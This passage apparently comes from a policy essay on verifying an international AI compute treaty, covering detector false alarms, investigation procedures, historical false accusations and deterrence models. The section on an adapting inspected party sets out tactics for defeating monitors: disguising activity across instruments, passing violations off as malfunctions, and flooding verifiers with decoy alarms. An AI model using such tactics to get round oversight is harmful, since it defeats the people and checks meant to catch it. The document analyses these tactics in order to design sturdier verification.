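Both schools look mainly at what happens after a system enters service. *Machine Failing*, an article on military software, argues that many important mistakes happen years earlier, when officials write the contract and engineers decide what to build. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

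During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air defence system, had 12 engagements. Three involved friendly aircraft, and two of those killed the crews. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false signs of an incoming missile. Ghost tracks contributed to one of the two shootdowns. Each radar could have passed a test by itself, because the false alarm appeared only when another radar was nearby.

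Perrow's theory explains the ghost tracks fairly well, but it explains less about the system's trouble telling friends from enemies, which had already shown up in training exercises. *Machine Failing* blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which engineers fix the requirements, then design, build and finally test the system. The soldiers who would use it had little say until the end, when changes were difficult and expensive.

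The article describes a similar case, that of the USS *Vincennes*, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s, an engineer had argued without success for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Tests of the system had also been too easy, because crews could work out roughly when a mock attack would come and from which direction.

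*Machine Failing* uses accidents that others had cited in support of the older theories, so it doesn't rely only on cases that suit its argument. But its cases are all American and, by its own account, the causes overlap. The argument is most useful as a warning that training staff can't fix a detector whose display hides the relevant number.

Leveson also puts the decisive mistakes in the design stage, and she adds that a system can fail when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander, a space probe, crashed because of a false alarm of this kind. Its landing legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a landing, as instructed, and shut down the engines while the probe was still in the air.

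Leveson disagrees with *Machine Failing* about the remedy. The article favours "agile" development, in which engineers build early versions, give them to users and revise them. Leveson considers it nonsensical to start building a safety-critical system before establishing what it must do. An AI verifier would have trouble following either approach completely. It would have to update its detectors as computing changed, but an update that reached every site at once could give them all the same fault.

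### When the inspected party adapts

In the calculations so far, shared failures happen by chance. But an inspected party that wants to cheat can look for them or create them. It has three general options: hide the activity, explain away the evidence, or give the verifier too many alarms to investigate.

A cheat will prefer a disguise that works against several instruments. One disguise can easily defeat both power meters and heat sensors, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat. The power plant that Wasil and colleagues imagine as a disguise would innocently explain both readings.

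The cheat can also admit the anomaly and call it a malfunction, which works best when real malfunctions are common. Suppose one of 1,000 monitored sites is cheating and fakes an equipment failure. If 5 per cent of honest sites have a real failure each year, the verifier sees about 51 failures and has a 2 per cent chance of being right if it accuses any one of those sites. If better equipment cuts the honest failure rate to 0.5 per cent, the verifier sees about six failures, and the chance rises to 17 per cent. Reliable sensors therefore make excuses less believable as well as reducing false alarms.

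An inspected party could also cause harmless alarms on purpose until the verifier's staff can't keep up. Suppose the staff can investigate 100 alarms a year and normally receive 90. If the inspected party provokes 300 more, and the staff choose at random, a real alarm has only a 26 per cent chance of being investigated, even though the detector's measured detection rate hasn't changed. The verifier might respond by raising its alarm threshold or ignoring that kind of alarm, which would help the cheat even more. But provoking alarms also brings inspectors to the cheat's sites, so the tactic makes sense only if the visits burden the verifier more than the cheat.

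The rule for combining alarms determines which tactic works for a cheat who fully controls one of two detectors. If the verifier requires both detectors to agree, the cheat can silence the one it controls and never be caught. If the verifier accepts an alarm from either, silencing that detector still leaves a 90 per cent detection rate, but the cheat can keep it permanently in alarm and overload the verifier with false alarms.

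Requiring any two of the three detectors to agree works better in both cases. If one detector is silenced, the other two must both raise an alarm, and the detection rate falls from 97 to 81 per cent. If one is permanently in alarm, an alarm from either of the others is enough, and false alarms in the invented example rise from 30 to about 1,990 a year. That would be a serious nuisance, but the verifier would at least notice that one detector's alarm never stopped.

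### What each remedy leaves

Using different physical channels addresses the problem of instruments that react to the same disturbance. A power meter and a network tap make a better pair than a power meter and a heat sensor, because a heatwave doesn't change the data passing between chips. Different channels don't help when the harmless event is itself large. The meteorological office's undeclared forecasting model would use power and move data between chips, and staff would talk about it. Every channel would detect it accurately, but the alarm would still be false.

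Using separate suppliers protects against a fault, or a deliberate weakness, in one manufacturer's product. Baker and colleagues instead propose that all parties use the same simple, open and jointly examined design, to reassure both sides that the monitoring devices aren't spying. Any flaw the examiners miss would then be in every data centre.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the choice with a device that doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors. The device records a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The inspected party can check every message sent to the verifier through a passive optical splitter, which copies the light in a cable but cannot alter it. An auditor can later demand the original data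 and compare them with the hash.

The proposal is an untested design, and it relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no cable bypasses the device. It could also produce false alarms. The operator has to keep all the original data, so an honest company whose storage failed could not answer the auditor. The next step in verification would be to rerun the work and compare the results, but AI models don't always give exactly the same output twice. Using separate suppliers would not prevent either problem. It would also do little for detectors that learn from examples if every supplier trained on the same public recordings and none of those included the kind of work that causes the false alarm.

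Random sampling makes the verifier less predictable. Baker and colleagues would use it for network data, for taking monitoring devices apart and for tracking chips. If a verifier inspected a random 5 per cent of sites each month, whether or not they had set off an alarm, a site that cheated for a year would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one visit. Decoy alarms wouldn't lower that chance, as long as the verifier reserved staff for the random visits. Inspectors would also find some violations that every detector had missed, which is the only direct way to learn about shared blind spots. But sampling easily misses brief or small violations, and it can't cover data centres that aren't on the verifier's list.

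Joint testing means running the detectors together on the same harmless work, in the positions they will occupy in use. It could have revealed the Patriot's ghost tracks, and it can show with fairly few cases that errors aren't independent. In 1,000 harmless cases, two independent detectors with false-positive rates of 1 per cent would both raise an alarm about 0.1 times on average. With the shared event, they would do so about five times, and the chance of seeing no joint alarm would be under 1 per cent. Proving independence is much harder, because showing that joint false alarms are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 cases without one.

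The tests would also have to include the event that affects several detectors at once. A trial run only in winter, for example, would not show how the detectors behave in a heatwave. If the inspected party helps to design the trial, it can point out harmless work that the verifier would not have thought of, but it also learns what the detectors miss. The verifier could keep some tests secret, as it might keep its alarm threshold secret, but the inspected party would then have less reason to accept the results.

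Of the four remedies, joint testing should probably come first, because its results would show whether the other three are working. A verifier that can't do it should assume that its detectors share some errors. Even a guess of 0.5 per cent would be safer than multiplying the error rates as if the errors were independent.

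## Investigating an alarm

Most of a verifier's alarms will probably be false, no matter how carefully it chooses and combines its detectors. Investigators therefore have to distinguish cheating from faults such as a broken cable, without exposing so many of an innocent party's secrets that nobody agrees to be investigated.

### The attribution problem

Cankaya sets out the problem of telling them apart in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. In the proposed system, network taps record hashes, as in the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data behind them so that computers can rerun the work and compare the results.

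If the results differ, the operator may have been cheating, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A cheat always has an excuse if the verifier dismisses every mismatch as a malfunction, but Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly under false positives if the verifier treats them all as violations.

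Both policies weaken deterrence. Suppose that cheating would gain a state *G* and that punishment would cost it *C*. The verifier punishes a cheat with probability *d* and an honest state with probability *f*. An honest state expects to lose *f* × *C*, while a cheat expects to gain *G* and lose *d* × *C*. Honesty is the better choice when

(*d* − *f*) × *C* > *G*.

If *G* is 10 and *C* is 100, *d* must exceed *f* by more than 10 percentage points. A verifier that detects half of all cheats but excuses nine out of ten of them as malfunctions punishes only 5 per cent of cheats, so a state can expect to gain by cheating. If an honest data centre has ten accidental mismatches a year and the verifier punishes a state for any mismatch, it would punish honest states almost as surely as cheats, and a state would have no reason to comply.

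In the mathematical model of arms control in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), a deal similarly becomes harder to sustain as false positives become more probable, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. An investigation is useful if it lowers *f* by much more than it lowers *d*.

Cankaya's paper does not cover what an investigation would involve because that is partly a political question. A reader of the draft objected that the detector's false-positive rate limits what any investigation can establish. The system would use AI programs to judge what a computation was for, and those programs will sometimes flag innocent work. A cheater could make its violations resemble the usual false alarms and wait for the verifier to start ignoring such alarms.

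The objection is right about any investigation that only consults the same detector again. In the invented example, an alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's detector leaves the odds of a violation at about 1 to 310. Running the detector again on the same readings wouldn't change those odds, but separate evidence could. If an inquiry cleared 99 per cent of innocent operators and wrongly cleared 10 per cent of cheats, about 40 of the year's 3,070 alarms would remain, and nine of those would be real. But the verifier would have to carry out all 3,070 inquiries, so the false-positive rate still limits how thorough each one can be.

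### The steps of an investigation

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating a mismatch. Each stage would require more disclosure, and the procedure must always end by attributing the mismatch to either technical error or malice. The paper doesn't provide such a procedure, so the steps below combine its method of checking records with common practice in arms control. No verifier has tried them on an AI agreement, so the times are guesses.

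| Step | What it could rule out | What it reveals | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | A passing fault in the checking equipment | Almost nothing new | Hours |
| Request an explanation | Clerical errors, known breakdowns | What the operator chooses to tell | Days |
| Disclose selected records in a protected setting | A false description of the recorded work | A short verdict, and a little more if the checks are repeated | Days to weeks |
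| Inspect on site | Undeclared chips, bypassed or faulty instruments | The layout, the equipment and perhaps unrelated secret work | Weeks to months |
| Make a finding | Nothing further | The reasoning, and possibly intelligence sources | Weeks |

Repeating the test takes little effort, but it can't resolve an alarm caused by an error in the original computation. If a cosmic ray corrupted the operator's output, the record contains the wrong output and every rerun will produce the right one, so the mismatch will look the same as if the operator had lied.

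The type of failure is a clue to the cause. If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, Cankaya counts the challenge as failed outright, although an honest operator may have lost a disk. If the data match the hash but the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have described the work falsely or the equipment may be faulty. Each side also has its own computer in the audit, and if the two computers' results differ, the verifier could be at fault.

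An honest operator can often explain a mismatch by pointing to a repair or a mistyped entry. A denial alone is almost useless as evidence, because guilty and innocent parties both deny wrongdoing. An explanation is more useful if the verifier can check something that follows from it, such as whether the same fault affected the neighbouring machine.

If the explanation isn't good enough, the operator can disclose selected records in a sealed computing environment at its own site. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link, and the operator supplies the original data. Each side's computer reconstructs the work, reruns it and checks it against the rules, for example by determining whether it was training or inference and whether the model was on an approved list. The computers release a result only if they agree. For innocent work, the verifier might get back only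 the hashes it sent. This step can show that the recorded work was what the operator declared, but not that the operator recorded all its work.

Inspectors on site can look for things missing from the records, such as a cable that bypasses the taps or a rack of undeclared chips, and they can take suspect parts to a laboratory. They will learn less about the past than about the present, because a finished training run may have left only a file, which the operator can copy elsewhere and delete.

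Someone also has to request the inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and reports that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the violator. It proposes letting anomalies in computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. But with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the invented verifier would send inspectors to investigate about 3,060 innocent jobs a year. An automatic inspection therefore needs a much higher alarm threshold than a request for an explanation.

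Andersson Sundén and colleagues also recommend a permanent international inspectorate, since states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. It might struggle to hire because, by their figures, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An understaffed inspectorate would take longer to establish that an alarm was false.

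Cankaya's requirement that every investigation end in a verdict of error or malice is too strict, because in some cases the evidence will never reveal the cause. Investigators should be allowed to report that they don't know the cause. Even then, they can sometimes establish that nobody broke the rule. How the other parties respond to a finding of malice is a separate decision.

The five steps together could take several months, which may be as long as the training run under investigation. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after the operator has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The verifier could carry out some of the steps at the same time. It could also require the operator to pause the suspect job, but then every false alarm would do more harm to an honest operator.

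### An allowance for faults

Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before anyone becomes suspicious. This allowance is meant to protect the operator from the verifier. During an audit, the verifier's computer reads confidential data that it cannot send out. But it could give a wrong answer on purpose, so that the two computers disagree and release no result. The verifier would learn one bit from this, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether a model has more than a trillion parameters. Twenty deliberate faults could identify one possibility out of about a million.

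The two sides could also agree on an allowance for the operator's faults. Suppose a data centre averages 10 accidental mismatches a year, each independent of the others. It will have more than 10 in about 42 per cent of years, so an allowance of 10 would often put an honest operator under suspicion. An honest operator would exceed an allowance of 18 in fewer than 1 per cent of years, but a cheat whose violations added an average of five mismatches a year would stay within it in 82 per cent of years.

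More reliable equipment makes cheating easier to detect. If accidental mismatches averaged one a year, an allowance of four would be enough to keep an honest operator's risk of exceeding it below 1 per cent, and the same cheat would exceed it 71 per cent of the time. An operator planning to cheat would therefore have a reason to make its equipment seem unreliable during the joint tests used to set the allowance.

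The verifier shouldn't automatically excuse every fault within the allowance. If it investigated a few at random, a cheat couldn't count on passing off violations as allowed faults.

### What an innocent party has to reveal

An operator that has done nothing wrong usually has to reveal something to prove it. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use the information in a war or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than the monitored state can safely allow, the two states will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one that they could trust each other to keep.

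Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to get past his guards. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

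Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. But refusal is weak evidence of guilt when innocent parties also have good reasons to refuse. If 90 per cent of guilty governments and 60 per cent of innocent ones would keep inspectors out of a ruler's palace, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. This is a serious objection to the rule, mentioned by Baker and colleagues, under which a verifier presumes that anyone who refuses a check is hiding something.

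Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would have been avoided if inspections hadn't threatened the regime. The evidence can't show this, since nobody knows whether American leaders would have accepted a clean report.

Daley expects a similar problem with AI, because the same data centre may be used for permitted research, commercial work, intelligence analysis and military work. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

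He argues that fear of exposure, restricted access and doubt reinforce each other. A state that fears exposing its secrets restricts what inspectors can see, which makes the other side less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, much as governments argued over the number of inspections in 1963. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the monitored state more afraid of exposure.

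Better technology can make it riskier for a state to hand over records to investigators. An AI system that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find other secrets in them. The state has to consider both what its rival could extract from the records today and what it might extract from stored copies with future systems.

Daley's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong these effects are, and negotiators have reversed them before. In talks on a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because of what Soviet inspectors would see. The Americans then proposed inspections at a single missile production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was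 a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Coe and Vaynman note that the Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They tolerated a higher risk of missing violations in exchange for inspections that both sides could accept.

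Cankaya's sealed audit limits disclosure in a similar way. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace it. These are cryptographic methods of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, so a company could prove that a job followed the rules without letting the verifier's computer read its data.

Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, such a proof can limit what a single check reveals. But a long series of harmless answers might still show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. He cites research that measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow tasks. That is far from showing that a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state. A proof also cannot determine who should rule on ambiguous evidence.

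Checks of recorded work can't clear a state suspected of running a hidden data centre, because the suspicion is about unrecorded work. Inspectors have to go and look. A neutral team could in principle see everything and report only whether the state was complying, but both sides would have to believe that the team was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated it.

### Three suspicions that inquiries did not bear out

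Three cases from the 1990s show how hard it can be for one state to check a suspicion about another. They are well known partly because the suspicions came to nothing, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

#### The *Yinhe*, 1993

In late July 1993, American intelligence agencies came to believe that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) identified them as thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas. Secretary of State Warren Christopher claimed to have "reliable information" and vowed to inspect the ship, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. China denied that the chemicals were aboard. The US Navy followed the ship for more than a month.

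*Spy vs Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) includes the recollections of John Tkacik, who was then a China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Tkacik recalled in 2001 that customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but couldn't open its doors because the cargo was packed too tightly. This seemed to support the suspicion, though it confirmed only that the container existed.

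American, Chinese and Saudi officials opened the container at the Saudi port of Dammam and found toys and ballpoint pens. A search of the ship's 600 containers found none of the chemicals. The State Department admitted this on 4 September, about six weeks after the first intelligence, and called the inconvenience to China and Saudi Arabia "unfortunate" (Los Angeles Times, *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*).

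The false alarm delayed the ship by weeks and damaged the United States' credibility. Tkacik said that Chinese officials cited the *Yinhe* from then on when they dismissed American intelligence. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* later suggested that the United States might be reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence. If so, the false alarm made it harder to act on later, better-founded alarms.

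The cause of the mistake remained in dispute. Some American officials speculated that the crew had unloaded the chemicals earlier or thrown them overboard. South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US bad light* objected that they had no evidence and that American forces had watched the ship all the way. According to the Stanford University News Service, a former engineer in China's missile programme named Hua had heard from sources in China that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped them. If so, the intelligence was right that the chemicals were meant to be shipped, but they were never aboard. Tkacik said that American analysts never worked out whether China had set them up or they had been unlucky.

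#### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers detected a small tremor, of about magnitude 3.5, near Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground at the site, with cables like those used in tests, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997). Two days after the tremor, a CIA alert told policymakers that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. The alert mistakenly gave the location of an earlier nuclear test instead of the tremor's most probable location, which was at sea.

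American diplomats complained to Russia in both capitals, and on 27 August the US government released a statement that the event had "explosive characteristics". But better information was already available. A prototype data centre for the test-ban treaty had automatically located the tremor under the Kara Sea about an hour after it happened (Richards and Kim, 1997). The water there is around 400 metres deep, so a secret test would have needed an enormous drilling operation, and there was no sign of one. Norwegian scientists had told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore.

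On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA published an outside panel's conclusions in *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997). The panel concluded that the tremor was almost certainly neither nuclear nor connected with the work at the test site. The satellites and seismometers were independent instruments, as a verifier would want, but they had detected two different events, and analysts had mistaken the coincidence for corroboration.

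The panel couldn't tell whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Richards and Kim were sure it was an earthquake, partly because there was an aftershock and partly because of how the strengths of two kinds of seismic wave compared. Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, found that comparison inconclusive and didn't give a firm cause, though they thought the offshore location suggested an earthquake. The region's most important monitoring station had been out of service for repairs. The panel's finding was still useful, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions and the panel could nearly rule one out without knowing the cause.

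The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had been carrying out weapons-related experiments at the test site. Russia said these involved no nuclear fission. Foreign observers might have been able to check this, but the United States had itself rejected a proposal to let international observers monitor similar experiments in Nevada. A Pentagon official called the idea unnecessary and imprudent.

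Russia demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. The false alarm also let opponents of the test-ban treaty argue that nobody could verify compliance, just as President Clinton was sending the treaty to the Senate. Richards and Kim thought the episode showed that verification was possible, because the network had detected and located a very small event. The government's mishandling of the result had damaged the reputation of a monitoring system that worked.

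#### Kumchang-ri, 1998–2000

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. The agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear reactor or a plutonium extraction plant there, despite having agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. North Korea denied this and demanded $300 million to let inspectors in.

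The United States refused to pay a fee for access to the site. In March 1999, North Korea agreed to let Americans visit more than once, and the United States promised to help it grow potatoes. That year the United States also gave several hundred thousand tonnes of food aid, which it insisted was humanitarian. If North Korea saw the food as payment, it had a reason to dig more suspicious tunnels.

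The first American team arrived in May 1999, nine months after the suspicion became public, and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and was unsuitable for a reactor. A second team visited in May 2000 and found no change.

The visits didn't establish what the tunnels were for. The State Department couldn't rule out that North Korea had intended them for another nuclear purpose, and nine months would have been long enough to remove equipment or abandon a plan. Inspectors verifying an AI treaty would have the same difficulty if they finally got into a suspected data centre and found power lines and cooling pipes but no chips. They could confirm that nobody was training a model there that day. To find out whether anyone had done so earlier, they would need records from before the visit, such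 as those of the building's power use and chip deliveries.

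## Deciding whether to accuse or punish

Investigators may find a site that looks harmless but be unable to tell what it was for, as happened at Kumchang-ri. The other parties then have to decide whether to accuse the suspected state, punish it or drop the matter, and they will sometimes be wrong. If they are wrong too often, members have a reason to cheat and honest states have a reason to stay out of the treaty.

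### Two conditions

As before, honesty pays only if (*d* − *f*) × *C* exceeds *G*, where *d* and *f* are now the yearly chances of punishing a cheat and an honest member, *C* is the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. A second condition applies to joining. If membership is worth *V* a year to an honest state before any punishments, joining pays only if

*V* > *f* × *C*.

A heavier penalty makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose cheating is worth 10 and the regime punishes half of all cheats.

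| Chance of punishing an honest member | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected yearly cost to an honest member |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 29 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 |

In the last row, an honest member expects to lose as much as a successful cheat would gain. A state that valued membership at 5 would join in the first two cases but not in the third.

Substituting the smallest deterrent penalty into the second condition gives *V* > *G* / (*d*/*f* − 1), where *d*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict. A regime that punished every cheat and half of its honest members would have a ratio of 2, the same as the regime in the last row, and its honest members would lose the same 10 a year.

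These rates are for a whole state over a whole year, after any investigation, so a detector's error rate per job is not a substitute for them.

### An argument about courts

The deterrence condition comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker's 1968 model has a would-be criminal compare the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Harris added wrongful convictions in 1970, and Png modelled both kinds of judicial error in 1986. A thief pays the penalty unless the court wrongly acquits, while an honest person pays it only if the court wrongly convicts. Honesty is the better choice if

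penalty / gain > 1 / (1 − chance of wrongful conviction − chance of wrongful acquittal).

This is the same condition in different notation, because *d* equals 1 minus the chance of wrongful acquittal. Raising the chance of wrongful punishment by one percentage point therefore weakens deterrence exactly as much as raising the chance of wrongful acquittal by one point.

Wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal weaken deterrence equally only if people care solely about average results. Most people mind a loss more when they have less, and in this model an innocent person who is punished has less than a punished thief, who keeps the loot. Rizzolli and Stanca show that wrongful punishment then weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does. They found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments in which people could steal from each other under different error rates, though both errors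 weakened deterrence. The difference disappeared when they held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so they found no sign of an additional reaction to injustice. Petty theft in a laboratory is a weak guide to how governments behave, because governments have to explain an unjust punishment to their own public.

In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2004) objects that the argument does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A speed camera can misjudge a car's speed, or the police can misread its number plate. The risk of being fined for someone else's speeding is the same whether or not a driver speeds, so it doesn't change the incentive to obey the limit. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be inspectors attributing a hidden data centre, owned through shell companies, to the wrong government. That mistake would barely affect deterrence, though it would still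 make membership less attractive.

Most of the detectors' errors are about the act, such as mistaking a weather simulation for training. Lando accepts the standard argument about these errors when the only choice is whether to comply. But a driver who can choose any speed may drive well below the limit if the speed camera is inaccurate. A developer under a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations might likewise stop at 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Lando cites earlier work that found too much caution more plausible than too little, unless measurement is very unreliable. False alarms could therefore lead developers to restrict themselves more than the treaty requires and forgo permitted research. Some might also give up altogether, because the risk of error makes the activity less attractive to enter.

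Economists disagree about whether wrongful convictions lower deterrence. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) defended the view that they do, and Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, challenged it again. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, adds that a criminal record means less when many people who have one are innocent. This may matter more for states than for individual offenders, because much of a state's punishment consists of other governments trusting it less. If half of all findings of guilt were wrong, those governments would have less reason to react to one, so a higher *f* would also reduce *C*.

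The conditions under which a state would join change if the regime also punishes outsiders. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could use economic sanctions and visa bans to pressure reluctant states into joining. A state might then be wrongly punished whether or not it joined, so only the difference between the two risks would affect its choice. The coalition could keep its members even if it often accused them wrongly, because leaving would be worse for them.

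### When the verifier also chooses

In these conditions the verifier is a machine with fixed error rates. In inspection games, which researchers have used to study arms control since the 1960s, the verifier is a player with its own interests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents the general problem as a statistical test extended to let the inspected party choose what to do.

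In the version in Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a false alarm costs both sides something. Suppose the verifier can decide each year whether to check. If the state is certain to comply, checking can produce only false alarms, so the verifier doesn't check. But then the state would do better to cheat, which would make checking worthwhile again. If the checks are good enough to deter, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides act unpredictably, and the state cheats with odds of

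(cost of a false alarm / benefit of catching a cheat) × (*f*/*d*).

A verifier decides whether to accuse a flagged state by weighing what catches and false alarms matter to the verifier itself. Suppose it considers catching one cheating state worth 20 false alarms. If a check is ten times as likely to flag a cheating state as an honest one, accusing a flagged state breaks even when the odds of cheating before the check are 1 to 200. If the check is only twice as likely to flag a cheating state, the break-even odds are 1 to 40. These odds also rise if the verifier's officials get more blame for false alarms, even when the detector stays the same.

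Avenhaus's remedy is for the verifier to commit to checking every time and to announce its false-positive rate in advance. A higher rate detects more violations, so the verifier should choose the lowest rate that makes complying better than cheating for the party being checked. In the earlier example, where the scores of harmless work and violations formed bell curves three standard deviations apart, that rate depends heavily on the penalty. Cheating again gains 10, and the regime punishes based on the detector's result alone.

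| Penalty | False-positive rate needed | Detection rate | Expected cost to an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 1 in 8,000 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 12 | 2.8% | 86% | 0.33 |
| Below 11.5 | no threshold deters | – | – |

In theory, the regime that harms honest states least on average punishes very rarely and very harshly. A sensible negotiator would not build a regime on that result, because it depends on the far end of the bell curve, where nobody has enough data to check the false-positive rate. A state might also doubt that the others would really impose so heavy a penalty. And an honest state punished by mistake would lose 40, far more than the average loss of 0.005.

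The verifier also has to make its promise believable. Its members could give it a fixed budget and inspection schedule, so that it keeps checking even if it finds no violations for several years. It could announce its error rate without disclosing exactly which readings trigger an alarm.

False alarms matter much less when someone clears them up before any punishment. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) model two surprise inspections a year at a nuclear plant, where a false alarm harms both sides and the year then continues. If each inspection has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, then to deter one, the operator's loss from being caught must be at least half of the gain from a violation that goes undetected for a full year. If the operator also loses an average of 1 per cent of that gain to false alarms at each inspection, the required loss rises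 only to about 51 per cent. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when they schedule inspections.

### Suspending an agreement that nobody broke

An agreement may have no court or police, so the most likely punishment for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this kind of punishment in a 1984 paper about cartels. Each firm has promised to limit its output but can see only the market price, and a low price could mean that someone cheated or that customers bought less. In their model, the firms respond to any price below a certain level by competing freely for a fixed period and then returning to the agreement.

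Price wars still occur in this equilibrium, even though nobody cheats. The firms can work out that weak demand caused each one, but they have to fight it anyway, because excusing low prices would make cheating profitable. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to arms control, where each state has imperfect information about what the other is building.

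Suppose an AI agreement is worth 10 a year to each side, a year of cheating gains another 10, and an alarm suspends the agreement for *T* years. If everyone is honest, the agreement lasts an average of 1/*f* years between suspensions, so its average yearly value is 10 / (1 + *fT*). A suspension costs *T* times that amount, and cheating raises the chance of one from *f* to *d*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

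(*d* − *f*) × *T* × 10 / (1 + *fT*) > 10, or *T* × (*d* − 2*f*) > 1.

With a detection rate of 50 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Yearly chance of a false alarm | Shortest suspension that deters, in whole years | Share of time suspended, though nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 13% |
| 15% | 6 | 47% |
| 25% | none is long enough | – |

In the last row, false alarms interrupt the agreement so often that it isn't valuable enough for anyone to protect. Longer suspensions can't help, because they make it even less valuable.

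Forgiving alarms also weakens deterrence, because some violations go unpunished. If the parties excused half of all alarms at random, both *d* and *f* would halve, and in the first row the suspension would have to last six years instead of three. The agreement would still spend 13 per cent of its time suspended. An inquiry does better because it excuses the innocent more often than the guilty. If it cleared 80 per cent of false alarms and wrongly cleared 20 per cent of real ones, three-year suspensions would again be enough, and the agreement would be suspended only about 3 per cent of the time.

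Downs and Rocke later argued in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), which is mainly about trade, that fairly weak enforcement can be best. Governments sometimes come under strong domestic pressure to break a rule, and a mild penalty lets them do so and later return to compliance. This is less reassuring for AI, because a country that trains a forbidden model still has the model after it returns to compliance, whereas a tariff can be set back to the agreed level.

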